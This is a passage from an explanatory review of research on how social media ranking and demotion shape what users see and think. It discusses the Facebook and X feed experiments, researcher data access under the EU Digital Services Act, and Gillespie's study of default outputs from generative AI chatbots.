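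Ranking can distort a study even if no posts are removed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithmic feed. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

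The baseline feed in this comparison was not Facebook's usual one, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency, or "break-glass", changes to Facebook's algorithm to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the changes may have been in effect for more than half of it. Guess and colleagues did not report them.

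The critique concerns Guess and colleagues' finding that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset, covering about a year, to measure how often people viewed news from reliable and unreliable outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the unreliable share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

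As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 items in the chronological feed were untrustworthy. The algorithmic feed would then have had about 59, or 41% fewer. If the emergency changes had cut its usual number by 24%, it would have had about 78 without them, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. But this calculation treats the two measurements as interchangeable and applies the full 24% to the whole experiment, and neither step is justified.

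Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with repeated reports against them. The period of lower exposure overlapped with the experiment but did not match it. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the effect of the changes was larger than 24%.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. This is a fair caution about applying their findings elsewhere, but it does not fully answer the criticism, because readers would assume it referred to some other algorithm, when the one in the study had itself changed partway through. The researchers had registered the experiment's design in advance, but Meta did not have to register its changes to the feed, and the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are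 still not public. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows that researchers are watching. They do not show that Meta did this, and the election is enough to explain the changes. They ask for consistent public disclosure of major ranking changes, which would at least have let readers see the problem in 2023.

### Who can get the data now

Elmas advised researchers to collect posts live, check old collections against a real-time sample, report when they collected their data and share it in full. Much of this has become harder since he wrote. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce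 publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers who study serious risks to society a legal claim to data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, describes two ways to use it. A researcher can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, usually through an API. For non-public data, a national regulator must first vet the researcher and the project.

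The data services that platforms offer researchers leave out much of what users see. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used two accounts to browse recommendations on Instagram during the 2024 US election and on TikTok during the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts as displayed, then looked for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's services for researchers. Meta's service excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts because they came from accounts with too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often for breaking the rules, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report these figures in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

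Platforms also withhold details about the posts they share, and these omissions matter as much as the missing posts. TikTok sends a user's browser 186 pieces of information with a post but gives researchers only 32 of them. Many of the details that companies withhold record the companies' own actions, including moderation labels and signs that they have demoted a post. Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that researchers can study how people use a platform but learn little about how it works, the same problem Gillespie complained about in 2015. Their audit used only one account on each platform, both set up to follow politics, and both companies have since revised what they count as public. According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), the API also omitted advertisements and TikTok's official videos, including its chief executive's response to a proposed American ban, which had more than 30 million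 views.

Regulators have begun to enforce the rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access to data. X then promised to give eligible researchers free access and to stop contractually forbidding them to scrape (automatically copy) public data from its pages. The Commission accepted X's plan and gave it six months to carry it out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although the board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient. X could still block scraping with technical barriers, and its promise of "appropriate volumes of data" specifies no amount.

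Vetted access to internal data could answer more of Gillespie's questions, but it has barely started. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Great Data Standoff* that applicants must specify the data they want without knowing what the company holds. A team including two of those researchers applied for TikTok data about the annulled Romanian presidential election on the day the system opened in October 2025. Their request included reported posts and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. The applicants had failed even to prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers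 from the start.

By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note from the first half of 2026 by the law firm Matheson, reports that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data on any researcher's behalf.

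Gillespie has become wary of what researchers give up for access to platforms. *The Fact of Content Moderation* (Gillespie, 2023) argues that solving the industry's problems "need not be our job" as researchers, at least not on the industry's terms. Companies give only some researchers access to their data, and he thinks this can draw those researchers too close to the companies. Researchers without access can also adopt the companies' way of thinking if they study only how to moderate better and never ask why a few firms should moderate at all. He admits that this argument is odd coming from a Microsoft employee.

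Gillespie does not object to researchers demanding data, and they have little choice if they want to study the question he raised in 2015. Bagchi and colleagues could challenge the Facebook experiment only because Meta had shared a second dataset, which it has not updated since 2022.

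## Whether ranking changes what people see and think

*Platforms Intervene* ends by claiming that the public culture on platforms is "in important ways, the outcome" of what companies choose, promote and discard. Counts of removed posts can't settle such a broad claim because they leave out ranking. The main rival view is that people's own choices about whom to befriend and what to read shape what they see more than any company does. Three researchers at Facebook published the best-known evidence for this view in May 2015, within weeks of Gillespie's essay.

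### The case for users' own choices

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They followed 226,000 stories about politics and other serious news shared between July 2014 and January 2015. They called a story cross-cutting if the people sharing it mostly held politics opposite to the reader's. The researchers measured how many cross-cutting stories remained at each step, from a friend posting a link to the user clicking on it.

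Friends made the largest difference, at least for liberals. If liberals had received news from random users, about 45% of it would have been cross-cutting, but only 24% of the news their friends shared was cross-cutting. For conservatives the figures were 40% and 35%. Facebook's ranking then made cross-cutting stories less likely to appear than like-minded ones, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. These are relative reductions, so ranking would have lowered the cross-cutting share for liberals only from 24% to about 22.5%. Liberals were also 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

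The researchers concluded that individual choices did more than algorithms to limit what people saw of the other side. If choice means clicking, their numbers support this only for conservatives, because for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. But the study is good evidence that Facebook's algorithm wasn't cutting people off from opposing news. Facebook (2015) was fair in describing the feed as "slightly more aligned with an individual's own ideology" than what friends shared.

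Much of the criticism was about the sample. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, noted that only 9% of adult American users stated their politics, and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements. That left about 4% of users, who probably treat political news differently from everyone else. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook researchers put the share at 25% of active American adults. The two figures seem to have different denominators, because the study's 10.1 million users are a quarter of only about 40 million people. The researchers agreed that their data could not describe the whole public. In the first online version of their study, they claimed to "conclusively establish" the result for Facebook on average, but in the version printed in June they limited the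 claim to the population they had studied.

A better sample would not have fixed the comparison between users' choices and the algorithm's ranking. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan argued in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) that nobody can weigh one against the other, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. The algorithm also learns from their earlier clicks. Users were about 10–15% more likely to click the same link at the top of the feed than in fortieth place. Zeynep Tufekci, another critic, objected in Fortune (2015) that people's preference for agreeable news was old and the algorithm was new. Evidence of the old preference is little help in judging what the algorithm adds.

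The study also measured only the political balance of what Facebook selected, not how much it selected. Friends' posts gave these users about 3.8 billion chances to see a serious news story, and 903 million of those (24%) appeared on screen. Some of the rest didn't appear only because people didn't scroll far enough, but how far they had to scroll depended on where the algorithm put the story.

### How a platform demotes a post

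Companies also use ranking to enforce standards. In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) uses the term "reduction" for when a platform leaves a post up but limits how widely it shows or recommends it. He drew on published policies and background conversations with a dozen or more employees of five large platforms.

His most detailed example is YouTube, which announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube pays people to rate a set of videos. The raters can check a video's claims online, and they follow the manual that Google gives to people who assess its search results. YouTube uses their ratings to train a classifier, software that estimates how the raters would have judged millions of other videos. Facebook seems to use the classifiers it already had for finding posts to remove.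 It deletes the posts with the highest scores and may demote those that score just below them.

The score then affects recommendations, which YouTube produces in two stages. Its software picks a few hundred videos that might suit a user, then ranks them. YouTube can exclude a borderline video from the first selection, so that it is never recommended however far the user scrolls. Or it can include the video but rank it lower, so that someone whose viewing history matches it very closely may still see it. YouTube can also apply either measure only to some users, for example by age or region. People who subscribe to the channel or search for the video can still find it.

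Users rarely notice when a platform demotes a post because, unlike a deleted post, it stays up and just reaches fewer people. Its author can't know how many people it would otherwise have reached, since that depends on who saw it early, what else was in the news and how the algorithm worked that day. The people who miss the post might also have shared it, so the effect grows. Gillespie complains that the best evidence still comes from surveys of people who suspect that a platform has demoted them. When he wrote, companies did not report individual demotions. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires them to explain demotions that enforce their terms, but borderline posts do not quite break the rules, so some demotions may fall outside that requirement.

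Mark Zuckerberg defended not banning such posts by arguing that a stricter rule would only move the problem, because wherever Facebook draws the line, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to that line. Gillespie is not convinced, and remarks that Zuckerberg's graphs of this look mathematical but are not. Employees gave Gillespie less noble reasons for demoting posts rather than deleting them. Demotion brings fewer accusations of censorship, and the company can probably still earn money from people who seek the posts out.

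YouTube said in 2019 that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check this, since YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline. Gillespie says that nobody outside the companies knows what effect reduction has.

### When Facebook demoted the news

Gillespie also counts demoting a whole subject as moderation, and the largest known case is Facebook's demotion of political content. According to CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021), the company began testing feeds with less political content in February 2021 on small groups in four countries, including the United States, and added four more countries that August. Facebook applied the policy worldwide in 2022 and announced its end in January 2025.

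Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined 5.2 million posts by 40 national American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. Facebook does not publish how many people see each post, so they used reactions, such as likes, as a substitute. For comparison, they collected posts by 21 non-news pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

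They estimated that reactions to a typical news post fell by 78%, from about 2,400 in the year to March 2021 to about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024. The news organisations had not cut back on posting. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78% over the same period, so people had not lost interest in Facebook generally. They had not obviously lost interest in news either, since visits to the websites of some of the same outlets stayed fairly steady.

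The researchers use other pages, such as sport and shopping, to estimate what would have happened to news without the policy. But when Facebook shows less news, it has more room for those pages, so the policy may have caused part of their rise. The causal estimates therefore probably exaggerate the policy's effect. The 78% fall in reactions to news does not depend on this comparison.

The timing fits the policy, but only loosely. Two especially sharp drops came close to known steps in the demotion of news, but the researchers found 399 policy announcements by Facebook over the nine years, nearly one a week, so any drop was likely to fall near one. The increase in average reactions around the time Meta dropped the policy is more persuasive. They almost doubled, from 633 to 1,193. But the statistical model places the start of the increase in early December 2024, a month before the announcement,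 though its margin of error just includes the announcement date. Donald Trump's return to office could also have revived interest in political news. The increase went to outlets of low and medium quality, not to the best ones.

Reactions are an imperfect measure of what people see, but it is hard to explain a fall this large and specific by users' choices alone. The fall is much larger than the few per cent that Bakshy and colleagues attributed to ranking, partly because they measured whether Facebook favoured one side's news over the other's, whereas Facebook later showed less news from all sides. Visits to news websites held steady, which suggests that many readers got their news elsewhere. Talaga and colleagues did not study whether anyone's opinions changed.

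### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that did measure opinions. The researchers were able to run it without X's cooperation because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov recruited active American users and asked which feed they normally used. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

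About three quarters of them had started on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among 1,206 users who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off among 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

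| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

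All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were, even though the group that could switch off was three times larger, so sample size does not explain the difference. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small shift, but it took only seven weeks. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample was too small to be sure.

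Neither switch changed which party people supported or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. These attitudes may be slow to change. But a separate experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite shifted affective polarisation on X by moving posts hostile to the other party up or down the feed.

To find out why only one direction mattered, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one. The algorithm also showed more posts from political activists.

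People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists. This changed their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still follow those accounts. That would explain why turning it off on X had no effect, and perhaps why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they took people off Facebook's algorithm in 2020.

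If this is right, the Facebook researchers drew the line between choice and algorithm in the wrong place in 2015. A user chooses to follow an activist, but the algorithm first showed them the activist, and the choice then continues to shape their feed. The effect is probably weaker on Facebook, where most friendships come from school, family and work, as Bakshy and colleagues noted. Giglietto and Marino (2026) say in *Beyond the share button* that systematic evidence on how platforms' decisions and users' behaviour interact is still lacking.

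The explanation is also partly inference. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers did not observe whether the new opinions would last without it. The people whose views changed came from the quarter of the sample who had been using the chronological feed. That group was somewhat older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the group may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as wanting more control over what they see. The researchers cannot tell from the experiment how much the algorithm had already changed the views of the other three quarters.

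The study by Gauthier and colleagues does not show that X meant to make anyone more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so conservative activists may have benefited from a system that favours posts that get a response. An earlier study they cite found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Gillespie's claim does not require a political motive. In the 2015 essay he wrote that platforms make some decisions that are "constrained in ways even they cannot recognize."

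### Gillespie on generative AI

Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, asked a similar question about software that writes the content itself. In spring 2023, he gave five prompts for short stories and news reports to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two versions of Microsoft's Bing AI, about 50 times each, to see what they produced when the prompt left details such as sexuality or class open. Only two of 398 stories about couples in love were clearly about a queer couple. In a story about discrimination at work, the main character was a woman in 195 of 200 responses. The tools did write about gay couples when he asked for them, but he argues that defaults matter because many users accept the first answer. He does not treat his counts as precise statistics, and companies have since replaced the models he tested. He only briefly connects this study to his work on platforms,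 warning that a few companies again get to decide what counts as fair, as "powerful, corporate intermediaries" have before. He adds that researchers can at least study which groups social media makes visible, whereas a chatbot writes each answer for one person, who can't tell what it usually leaves out.
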